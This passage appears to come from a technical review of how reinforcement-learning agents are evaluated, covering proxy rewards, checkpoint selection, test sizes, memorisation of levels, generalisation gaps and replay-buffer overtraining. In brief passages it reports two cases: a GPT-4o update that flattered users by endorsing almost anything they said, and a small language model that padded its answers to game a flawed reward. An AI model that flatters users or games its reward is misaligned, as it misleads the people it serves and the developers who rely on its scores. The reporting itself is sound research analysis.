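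For chatbots, Lambert describes experiments in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people, while the agent trains against a smaller reward model that learned from the gold model's labels. A related design keeps a separate reward model for testing. The gold model is easy to query, but it is also a proxy, so agreement with it doesn't prove that people would be satisfied.

A trusted score also has to cover the fault that occurs. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model endorse almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the offline benchmarks had looked good and users in a trial had preferred the new version. Expert testers reported that it "felt off", but none of the release tests measured excessive agreement.

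### Choosing a checkpoint without inflating its score

*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many implementations return the final policy, which is not guaranteed to be the best. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score is also unreliable, because that score is partly luck, like the top score among the 1,000 equally good policies in the previous section.

*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, tests about 20 checkpoints per run on 100 episodes each. The best checkpoint scored 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher than the average of the last five, depending on the training method. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 50 per cent and their results were independent, luck alone would raise the best score by about 9 points. But some of the difference was real. When the task was closing a dishwasher, one method's runs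 peaked at 97.0 per cent on average and ended at 27.2 per cent, a fall too large to be chance.

When a score is used to compare training methods, researchers should decide in advance how to calculate it. *BiGym 2.0*, for example, reports the average of the last five checkpoints. Machado and colleagues similarly recommend the average over the last episodes of training, which penalises a method that peaks and then collapses.

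Someone who wants to use the policy would rather keep the best checkpoint. This requires dividing the held-out levels into a validation set for choosing the checkpoint and a test set for scoring it. Rescoring the chosen checkpoint on new episodes of the validation levels would remove the effect of lucky episodes, but the checkpoint might still suit those levels unusually well. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, selects checkpoints on validation tasks and keeps its benchmark tasks for the final scores. The model must also not have trained on the test set at any earlier stage.

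*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects to a similar two-stage method for choosing training settings because noise can make a worse candidate win the selection, so the final score tends to underestimate the best performance available. This is a problem when measuring how good a method can be. But the test score is still a fair estimate of the chosen policy's performance, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to use it.

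Taking the best of several noisy results can also change which method appears to win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examined SUNRISE, an Atari method whose reported scores used the best of eight configurations for each game. Much of its apparent advantage over the competing method DER came from this selection. Small tests can make rankings unreliable even without selection. Verma describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

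### A small language model with an exact verifier

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, trained a small language model with a verifier that makes no mistakes. The model receives a request to a security gateway, described by ten features such as the tool and the user's role, along with the gateway's decision to allow or block it. It must name a set of features that forces the decision and includes no unnecessary ones. The model isn't given the gateway's nine rules, but it has thirty turns to test altered requests and candidate answers. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can determine every correct answer.

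The true reward here is exact minimality, the share of answers that are sufficient and contain no unnecessary feature. The training reward also gave partial credit, which made it a proxy. The model first learned from 148 solutions by larger models, then trained for 25 steps of reinforcement learning on new random requests.

On the 24 requests that Arunkumar and colleagues used to monitor training, exact minimality rose from 63 to 83 per cent. On 64 other requests, it was 53 per cent before reinforcement learning and 56 per cent after. If training had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as this 3-point one about 80 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.80).

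The contrast between the two sets resembles overfitting, but it is not a generalisation gap, because both sets were held out from training. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the rise as a gain on the training distribution that did not transfer, but chance could explain it. The rise from 63 to 83 per cent is an increase from 15 correct answers to 20. In the most favourable case, where the model gained five answers and lost none, a two-sided sign test gives *p* = 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.06, which still misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

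The larger set is also too small to settle the matter. The model answered 34 of the 64 requests correctly before reinforcement learning and 36 after. If the two scores came from separate sets of requests, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.531 \times 0.469}{64} + \frac{0.563 \times 0.437}{64}} \approx 0.088$$

or 8.8 points. Both versions answered the same requests, so a paired calculation is more precise. It depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. A *p*-value of 0.80 implies about 16 changes, with nine answers gained and seven lost, which gives

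$$\sqrt{\frac{16/64 - (2/64)^2}{64}} \approx 0.062$$

or 6.2 points. A rule of thumb from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the same figure. Wang found that the paired standard error for two language models is usually close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is now the accuracy and *n* the number of questions.

The 95 per cent interval for the effect of training therefore runs from about −9 to +15 points. A true gain of 20 points is unlikely, but a useful gain and a real loss are both possible. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not change held-out accuracy, but 64 requests are too few to establish that.

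Miller gives a formula for the number of levels a test needs. In simplified form it is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and *v* is the variance of the difference on a single level. For a 5 per cent false-positive rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. If a quarter of the answers change, as here, *v* is about 0.25. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes

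$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 785$$

requests, with both versions answering all of them. With separate requests for each version, it takes about 1,550 per version. A test with 64 requests can reliably detect only a difference of about 17.5 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this kind of calculation.

Larger tests cost more because they use more GPU time. Arunkumar and colleagues needed 3.4 to 4.7 GPU hours to test a reinforcement-learning-trained model on 112 requests. At that rate, 785 requests would take 24 to 33 hours, compared with about 30 for their whole study.

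When a model's answers vary between attempts, averaging several attempts per level can reduce the number of levels needed. In an example by Miller with difficulty spread evenly across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang shows a similar gain from averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. On 500 programming problems, this increased the difference between two training runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Repeating attempts would not have helped with the security gateway, because the tests always took the model's most probable output.

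An earlier run in the same study had a reward gap because its training reward gave more weight to naming enough features than to leaving out unnecessary ones. On the 24 requests, the average reward rose by 0.012 while exact minimality fell from 58 to 33 per cent. The model had learned to pad its answers, and the average number of surplus features grew from 0.5 to 2.0. The reward and exact minimality were measured on the same requests, so a change of levels cannot explain the divergence. Arunkumar and colleagues then gave exact minimality half the weight and deducted points for surplus features, and used this corrected reward for the run that ended at 56 per cent.

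They also repeated that run from a separately trained copy of the starting model, with the same reward and settings. Exact minimality fell to 6 per cent on the 64 requests, and the training reward fell too, which matches the table's pattern for unstable training. The standard errors above account for variation from the choice of requests, but not for variation between training runs. Measuring the latter requires several complete runs. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), for example, reports both the observed return and the true performance, each averaged over ten runs with a 95 per cent interval.

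## When the same starts and levels repeat

An exact score protects an agent from overfitting only while new episodes keep presenting new situations. Anyone judging a training run should therefore check how many distinct levels the agent meets and whether the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always produce the same result.

A developer can test whether a level is deterministic by recording the actions from one episode, restarting the level and replaying those actions without reacting to the screen. If the score matches every time, a program could succeed by memorising the sequence of actions.

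Counting levels takes more care, because a thousand random seeds can produce a thousand nearly identical levels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a policy that controls a communication network and may fail on new traffic if it trains on only one recording. The book recommends holding out whole scenarios, such as days of heavy load or link failures, as well as seeds. A fixed set of maths problems for a language model is also a set of levels.

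### A program that memorises a list of actions

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and each game in the original Arcade Learning Environment started in the same state, so the outcome depended only on the player's actions. Machado and colleagues used the Brute, a search algorithm some of them had developed, to show how far a program could exploit this.

The Brute treats the whole history of an episode, every action and screen so far, as its current state. It stores these histories as a tree and works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the one with the highest score. It then replays the actions on that branch, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to learn what an action does after a given history. But nothing the Brute learns carries over to a similar screen reached by another route.

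Sticky actions break this strategy. At each step, the environment ignores the agent's new choice *a*<sub>t</sub> with probability ς and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Machado and colleagues recommend ς = 0.25. A new action then takes effect immediately 75 per cent of the time and after one repeat about 19 per cent of the time. A memorised list with 20 changes of action runs unaltered in only about 0.3 per cent of episodes (0.75<sup>20</sup>). An agent that watches the screen can see that its move came late and adjust.

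The table compares the Brute with DQN (deep Q-network), the method Mnih and colleagues introduced for Atari. Each score is the average over the last 100 episodes of training, which lasted 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
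| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's score in Asterix fell by 96 per cent and DQN's by 11 per cent. DQN's drop of 378 points was smaller than the standard deviation between its deterministic runs, 420 points. Without sticky actions, the Brute would have looked like the better player of both Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it was ahead of the best learning method in 45 of 55 games.

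Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. Some researchers made the agent wait for a random number of steps, up to *k*, before its first move. This creates at most *k* + 1 different starts, and a program like the Brute can memorise a sequence for each. In Freeway, the wait has no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it can also ruin good play. In Q*bert, for example, one wrong jump can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can do nothing just before it lands near the edge, so a repeated action will probably do no harm.

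### Memorising whole mazes

Sticky actions defeat the Brute because it chooses each move by looking up the exact history of the episode. A neural network that reacts to the current screen can still memorise a level despite them. In the maze experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that agents with a perfect return on their training mazes had an average return on new mazes that ranged from −0.1 to 2.1 as the number of training mazes rose from 10 to 10,000.

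Zhang and colleagues tracked the gap during training by adding a test worker, a copy of the agent that regularly fetched the latest network weights and played held-out mazes. It sent no updates back, so the network never learned from those mazes. The held-out return fell as training went on for a few agents with small training sets, but it stayed stable for many others, so stopping early would not have closed most of the gaps.

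Mazes with randomly flipped rewards can only be memorised, so training scores on them show how much the networks could store. With a flip probability of one half, agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes earned 2.0 on them, and agents trained on 10,000 earned 1.2. Both groups averaged −0.1 on new mazes. These networks could therefore memorise about a thousand small mazes almost completely, so a training set of a few hundred levels may be small enough to memorise.

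However, a network that can memorise its levels does not always do so. The agents trained on 1,000 mazes with correct rewards could have memorised them all, yet they also earned 2.0 on new ones. The type of network is part of the reason. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, which suits a game where an object's value does not depend on its position. Fully connected networks, which lack this feature, earned just as much on the training mazes but averaged only 1.6 on new ones. Larger convolutional networks memorised random rewards better than the standard ones. With 100 or more correctly rewarded training mazes, they also did at least as well on new mazes, so shrinking the network is not an obvious cure for overfitting.

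Adding randomness during training, through random starting places in each maze or sticky actions, only slightly improved how agents did on new mazes. The agents still learned the randomly flipped rewards almost perfectly. Making the actions stickier also didn't make the training mazes a useful test for overfitting, because at every degree of stickiness, agents trained on 10 mazes scored about as well on their own mazes as agents trained on 10,000 did on theirs.

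### How many levels are enough?

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a single coin. Only the coin earns a reward, and the reward is fixed, so the return is enough to tell whether the agent solved the level. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, by agents using the IMPALA architecture, a fairly deep convolutional network.

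| Training levels | Solved in training (%) | Solved in test (%) | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The training scores vary by less than two points and are highest for the agents that generalise worst. A developer who saw only those scores would choose the agent trained on 100 levels, which fails on a third of new levels. When the supply of levels is unlimited, almost every episode uses a new one, so the training score also fairly measures performance on new levels. The small negative gap between training and test scores in that case is within the variation between runs.

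Levels can repeat many times without causing much overfitting. The agents with an unlimited supply met about 2 million levels. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, each level in the set of 100 came up about 20,000 times and each level in the set of 16,000 about 125 times. The second group still had a gap of only 0.3 points. (New levels also put the coin at the far right, so these scores cannot show whether an agent seeks the coin or just the end of the level.)

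The number of levels needed depends on the network and the task. The gap fell below two points at 4,000 levels with the IMPALA network and at 16,000 with a smaller network of three convolutional layers. Cobbe and colleagues also built RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 squares around it and needs memory to find the exit. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2 per cent of them but only 87.5 per cent of new ones, and the gap fell below two points only at 64,000 mazes. Because the number varies, a developer who can generate levels can train on sets of increasing size and see where the held-out score stops rising.

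Training on more levels can even raise the training score. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 1,600 levels averaged 10.4 on those levels, while agents trained on an unlimited supply averaged 16.0. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which lets agents learn skills on some levels that help them on others.

When levels are few, the gap between training and held-out returns needs a baseline. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares agents with a player that presses buttons at random on the same levels, a baseline that takes only minutes to measure. In Heist, a Procgen game, agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on those levels, against 3.54 for random play. On held-out levels, their return after 8 million steps was 2.88, statistically indistinguishable from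 the 3.15 of random play, and it did not improve with longer training. The agents therefore improved only on the levels they had trained on.

### Other versions of the same Atari game

Atari games have a limited supply of levels, but many cartridges included variations for human players. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these variations in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* to test whether DQN had specialised to the version it trained on. They trained it on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, with sticky actions, then tested it on other versions without further training.

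In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. DQN scored 31.4 on the default version, but 15.8 on a version where the vehicles look the same but some speed up and slow down. An agent that learned this second version from the start scored 29.9 after the same amount of training, so the version was not much harder.

A third version adds buses, more vehicles and higher speeds. DQN scored only 0.2 on it, while always repeating the single best action scored 5.0, so what the agent had learned made it play worse than if it had ignored the traffic.

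These tests change the conditions, so a lower score is not a generalisation gap in the sense used here. How scores change during training is better evidence of overfitting. Farebrother and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every 500,000 frames and tested each copy on the other versions. In two of the three Freeway variations, the score rose and then fell as training on the default version continued. The agent had begun to learn something that carried over to other versions, but lost it with further training. The other games showed no clear rise and fall.

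More recent agents specialise too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the memory of 17 Atari games to create about 30 variations, most meant to be easier than the original. In one version of Freeway, the cars don't move. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, but their average performance dropped on the variations with every training method tested. People who had practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes adapted far better.

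In Pong, for example, such an agent may have learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, because the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball. The agent then misses if the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This shortcut earns real points in ordinary Pong, so it is fine for someone who wants only a high score there, but it is a fault if people expect the agent to follow the ball.

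### Why a new level can hide what is in plain view

The failures so far look like those of a supervised model that memorised its examples. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, 2021) identify another problem that comes from acting over many steps. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance.

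The robot can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so training favours using the map. Suppose that, after only a few training zoos, it reads a new map correctly 80 per cent of the time. It should then peek in a new zoo, even though peeking was the worse choice in every training zoo. With many more training zoos, it might read new maps correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, and the map would become the better choice.

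A problem is a Markov decision process if the agent sees everything relevant to its decision, and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) if something relevant is hidden. A zoo map may show exactly where the otters are, but a robot that may misread the map is in much the same position as one that can't see their location. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge rather than from what it can observe.

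Write *D* for the evidence from the training levels and *P*(*M* | *D*) for the probability, given that evidence, that *M* is the true environment. If the probabilities are well chosen, a policy's expected return in testing is its average over all the environments that remain possible:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}[J_M(\pi)]$$

Ordinary training maximises the return on the training levels alone, as though the agent had no doubt about the rest.

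Ghosh and colleagues showed the consequences with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing one point for each wrong guess. DQN learned to give a fixed answer to each picture. This worked on the training pictures, but when it misjudged a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer for the rest of the episode.

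Suppose that, given the evidence from training, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1 (the numbers are invented). An episode ends after at most 20 guesses. The agent knows the answer to every training picture, so all three strategies below earn a perfect 0 in training.

| Strategy on the new picture | Expected return |
|---|---|
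| Always answer "shirt" | −8.0 |
| Guess at random, with well-chosen probabilities | −1.7 |
| Try shirt, then coat, then dress | −0.5 |

The first strategy fails with probability 0.4 and then loses 20 points. The last strategy loses one point if the answer is "coat" and two if it is "dress", so its expected return is −(0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = −0.5. This strategy requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses.

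An agent without memory has to guess at random. If it gives answer *i* with probability π<sub>i</sub>, and that answer is right with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the expected number of wrong guesses is

$$\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

when the limit of 20 is ignored. Setting π<sub>i</sub> in proportion to √*p*<sub>i</sub> makes this as small as possible. Here the agent would say "shirt" 47 per cent of the time, "coat" 33 per cent and "dress" 19 per cent, and would make about 1.7 mistakes on average.

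This explains why randomness sometimes helps an agent on new levels, and why adding the same amount everywhere can fail. The best amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. In a familiar maze it should walk straight to the exit, but in an unfamiliar one it may need to try several directions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general methods of making a policy more random can do arbitrarily badly because they don't account for this uncertainty.

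Keshari's results also show that randomness can either help or hurt. He tested each trained policy twice on held-out levels, once sampling actions from the policy's probabilities and once always taking the most probable action. In the game Miner, sampling averaged 5.93, while always taking the most probable action averaged 0.60, below the 1.17 of a player that presses buttons at random. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action did better, with 25.8 against 22.9. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, so some of their randomness may come from unfinished training. A developer should test an agent with the same rule for picking actions that it will follow in use.

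The zoo and the guessing game don't show how much of an ordinary generalisation gap comes from hidden information and how much comes from the network failing to recognise new levels. Both problems shrink as the number of training levels grows.

### What the remedies achieve

Adding levels has the largest measured effect in CoinRun. The table compares this with the effects of changing the network and of regularisation, which discourages memorising. The regularised agents used both L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The CoinRun figures are percentages of levels solved, and the others are average returns or scores.

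| Change | Task | Training levels or version | New levels or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 500 to 4,000 training levels | CoinRun | 99.2 → 97.7 | 80.3 → 95.9 |
| From the three-layer network to IMPALA | CoinRun, 500 levels | 97.9 → 99.2 | 70.5 → 80.3 |
| From a fully connected to a convolutional network | Mazes, 100 levels | 2.1 → 2.1 | 0.9 → 1.2 |
| L2 and dropout | Freeway, cars that vary their speed | 31.4 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 20.6 |
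| L2 and dropout | Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 → 623 | 259 → 456 |
| L2 and dropout | Breakout, invisible bricks | 72.5 → 34.1 | 43.4 → 31.0 |

The gap alone is a poor guide, as Breakout shows. Regularisation reduced the difference between the two versions from 29 points to 3, but the agent became worse at both. Dropout slows learning, and with another 50 million frames the regularised agent nearly caught up on the default version. The improvement in Space Invaders is uncertain because the regularised runs varied widely (standard deviation 221). In the Freeway version with buses, regularisation raised the score from 0.2 to 5.8, only slightly better than repeating one action.

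Farebrother and colleagues found a larger benefit when the agent could continue training on the new version. In that Freeway version, an agent that started from the regularised network scored 25.4 after 50 million more frames, compared with 22.5 for one that started from the ordinary network. An agent that learned from scratch scored only 7.5 after 100 million frames.

Cobbe and colleagues tested L2 regularisation and dropout separately in CoinRun with 500 training levels. Both narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and new levels, though dropout had less effect. They also tried data augmentation (covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours) and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network using averages over a batch of data). Each improved the score on new levels. Combining L2, augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than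 using one of them, so they may all address much the same weakness.

Randomness helped more than any of these methods. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased the entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. They trained these agents for twice as long because learning was slower.

Randomness did little in the maze study, but that study used a different game and a different kind of randomness. The maze agents already had some entropy regularisation, and Zhang and colleagues added random starts and sticky actions, which a network can handle while still following a memorised route. A higher entropy bonus changes the policy itself. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a great deal between environments, and neither study offers a way to predict it for a new task, so a developer has to measure it on held-out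 levels.

Ghosh and colleagues designed LEEP so that an agent acts more randomly when it is more uncertain. The method trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels. With 200 levels, each resample leaves out about 37 per cent of them. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. It acts almost deterministically on levels where the four policies agree and tries several actions where they disagree.

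LEEP earned clearly higher returns on new levels than PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training method, in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. Each game had 200 training levels. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's return on new levels fell below that of the untrained network during training, and LEEP avoided this decline. Training several policies without LEEP's penalty helped less, so the benefit did not come only from having more networks.

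### Getting more from the levels available

Some tasks have few levels and no generator to produce more. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for ways to make better use of a small set of levels. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) start with a trained agent in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They train new networks to copy the agent's choices on states from its training levels, a process called distillation, and then average the new networks' outputs.

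In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target, each level places the arm's shoulder at a different angle around the target. With four training levels, a single copy earned a return of 0.78 on new levels, and an average of 100 copies earned 0.98. Both earned 1.17 on the training levels. Doubling the number of levels helped more than averaging did, raising a single copy's return on new levels to 1.11, so adding levels is still the better choice if a developer can get them.

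The states used for copying also matter. In a harder version of the task, Weltevrede and colleagues added episodes from the same training levels but with the arm starting in random poses. The return on new levels rose from 0.39 to 0.49. They found a similar benefit in Four Rooms, a navigation task, where a separate exploring agent played the start of each episode to make the states more varied. An average of ten copies trained on these states did significantly better on new levels than the original agent. Collecting the extra data took about 12 per cent as many environment steps as training the original agent.

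Another approach is to generate levels from recorded experience. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents inside a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next in a game. On held-out levels of seven Procgen games, these agents outperformed agents that learned directly from the recordings. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) instead changes the agent's network so that it learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the state. According to the paper, many earlier methods of removing information from the network's input are unreliable on new levels.

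A developer with only one training level and a few spare ones can also use the spare levels to guide training indirectly. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO trained on a single fixed environment kept improving there, while its return on new levels stayed low. The paper's method runs each candidate policy on a set of validation levels and uses only the final returns to adjust the training reward. The agent never learns from individual steps on those levels, but they still influence the final policy, so they cannot also serve as the test set.

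## When stored experience is reused

A developer should also check how many times the agent trains on each recorded step and whether it can still collect new ones. Even with an exact score and plenty of levels, an agent can stop improving because it trains too often on too little experience. Its return is then low on the training levels too, so comparing returns on training and held-out levels won't reveal the problem.

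### How often the agent trains on each step

Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer. Each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes the usual design, in which new steps overwrite the oldest ones once the buffer is full. Each update trains the network on a random sample from the buffer, called a minibatch.

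The replay ratio is the number of updates per new environment step. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard DQN setting as one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, with a buffer of one million steps.

The replay ratio and the minibatch size together determine how often the agent reuses a step. In a full buffer of *N* steps, each step stays for *N* further steps of play. With replay ratio *u*, the agent makes *uN* updates in that time, and each update draws *b* of the *N* steps. On average, the agent therefore trains on each step

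$$uN \times \frac{b}{N} = ub$$

times. With a ratio of 0.25 and minibatches of 32, that is 8 times. With a ratio of 32 and minibatches of 256, it is 8,192 times.

If the buffer keeps everything, the agent reuses early steps more than later ones, because they are available for longer and the buffer holds fewer other steps at first. In a run of *T* steps, the agent trains on step *t* about *ub* ln(*T*/*t*) times. With one update per step (*u* = 1), minibatches of 256 (*b* = 256) and a million steps, that is about 1,770 times for step 1,000 and about 180 times for step 500,000.

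### How correct rewards lead to wrong values

Methods that reuse experience usually rely on bootstrapping, as DQN does, so the value network's own estimates form part of its training targets. Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the estimated return after taking action *a* in state *s*. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

$$\left(r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s', a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

where *r* is the recorded reward, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action the current policy would take there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and *Q̄* is a slightly older copy of the network.

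The reward and the next state come from the buffer, but *a*′ may be an action the agent has never tried. Suppose the network overrates it by 10 points. With γ = 0.99, the target for the previous step is 9.9 points too high, even though the recorded reward is correct. The value network learns the inflated target, and the policy shifts towards the overrated action. When the agent tries that action, the lower-than-predicted result corrects the estimate, but if the agent makes many updates first, the error spreads to earlier states.

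The error can also grow. A network uses the same weights for similar inputs, so raising one estimate may raise others. Suppose every 1-point rise in *Q*(*s*, *a*) raises the estimate for the untried action by 1.05 points. Each round then multiplies the error by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and after 100 rounds the error is 48 times as large.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, that estimate is too high on average, even if the errors in the individual estimates are random and average zero. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 in the other, so it averages +0.5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages almost +1.

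Pessimistic methods lower uncertain estimates. A common version trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate for each action. If the networks' errors are independent, an action in this example scores +1 only when both networks overrate it, which happens with probability 1/4. The higher of the two actions' scores is then +1 with probability 7/16 and −1 otherwise, so it averages −0.125, which is a smaller bias than before but slightly negative.

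Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, give the general form:

$$Q^{\beta}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - \beta\, Q^{\sigma}(s,a)$$

Here *Q*<sup>μ</sup> is the average of several networks' estimates, *Q*<sup>σ</sup> is the standard deviation of those estimates, and β sets the degree of pessimism. With two networks and β = 1, the formula gives the lower estimate. However, networks that train on the same buffer share many errors, and a disagreement penalty cannot remove an error they all make.

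### Overtraining on early experience

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an agent trains too much on its first steps. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside value networks, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. Another collected 100 steps, made 100,000 updates on them and then continued normally. After almost a million new steps, the second agent had not recovered.

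Nikishin and colleagues call this the primacy bias. The agent overfits its early experience, which harms its later learning. Making 100,000 updates on 100 steps is unrealistic, but an agent with nine updates per step also did badly on the same task. When the researchers gave that agent's replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, the new agent learned quickly. The failing agent had therefore collected useful data but couldn't learn from it.

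As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights but kept the buffer. For SAC, they reset all layers every 200,000 steps. Across tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, resets raised the average score over the middle half of runs from 501 to 656, though the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped. For DrQ, a method that learns from images, the average rose from 569 to 762, and the intervals did not overlap.

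Resets helped more at higher replay ratios, and with 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance. On a task where SAC already did well, resets caused only brief drops in performance. Also emptying the buffer was very harmful, because the new layers then had little data to learn from.

### Measuring error on held-out steps

These experiments do not show whether the network memorised its data. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, looked for more direct evidence by measuring the TD error on steps kept out of training. They recorded the experience of one SAC agent controlling a simulated swimming fish, then trained other agents on this log with 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step.

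All the new agents received the same data, so differences in exploration could not affect the results. Higher replay ratios still hurt performance, even after Li and colleagues shuffled the log to stop the data distribution from changing over time. Agents with more updates generally had lower temporal-difference (TD) error on their training steps (except at 20 updates) but higher TD error on held-out steps.

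Li and colleagues then tested whether held-out error could identify the best replay ratio. They ranked the four ratios by return, with rank 1 the best, so picking at random would give an average rank of 2.5. On the fish task, picking the ratio with the lowest held-out error gave an average rank of 1.36, while picking the one with the lowest training error gave 2.44. Over seven tasks the averages were much closer, at 1.61 for held-out error and 1.70 for training error, so the fish task makes held-out error look more useful than it usually is.

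The comparison also needs a shared buffer because TD errors tend to grow as an agent finds larger rewards, so an agent that has learned nothing may have the smallest error. The targets also keep changing, and Li and colleagues say a high held-out error does not by itself prove overfitting.

### Memorised data or diverging values?

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues dispute the overfitting explanation. They repeated the overtraining experiment on a task where a robot finger spins an object, with 1,000 random steps and up to 100,000 updates. The estimated values rose to extreme levels even for the recorded steps. A network that had merely memorised its data should have estimated those values correctly. The agents could still learn afterwards, but they took longer the more they had been overtrained.

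One likely cause of the divergence was that the value network overestimated untried actions. When Hussing and colleagues penalised the policy for choosing actions unlike those in the buffer, the values diverged much less. They then rescaled the value network's internal features to a fixed length, which stopped the divergence entirely in this experiment. Across 15 control tasks, agents with this change and 8 updates per step performed about as well on average as agents with resets and 32 updates per step.

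Diverging values are easy to detect when rewards have a known limit. If each reward is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. An average estimate of several thousand must therefore be wrong. (SAC also adds a bonus for varied actions, which changes the limit somewhat.)

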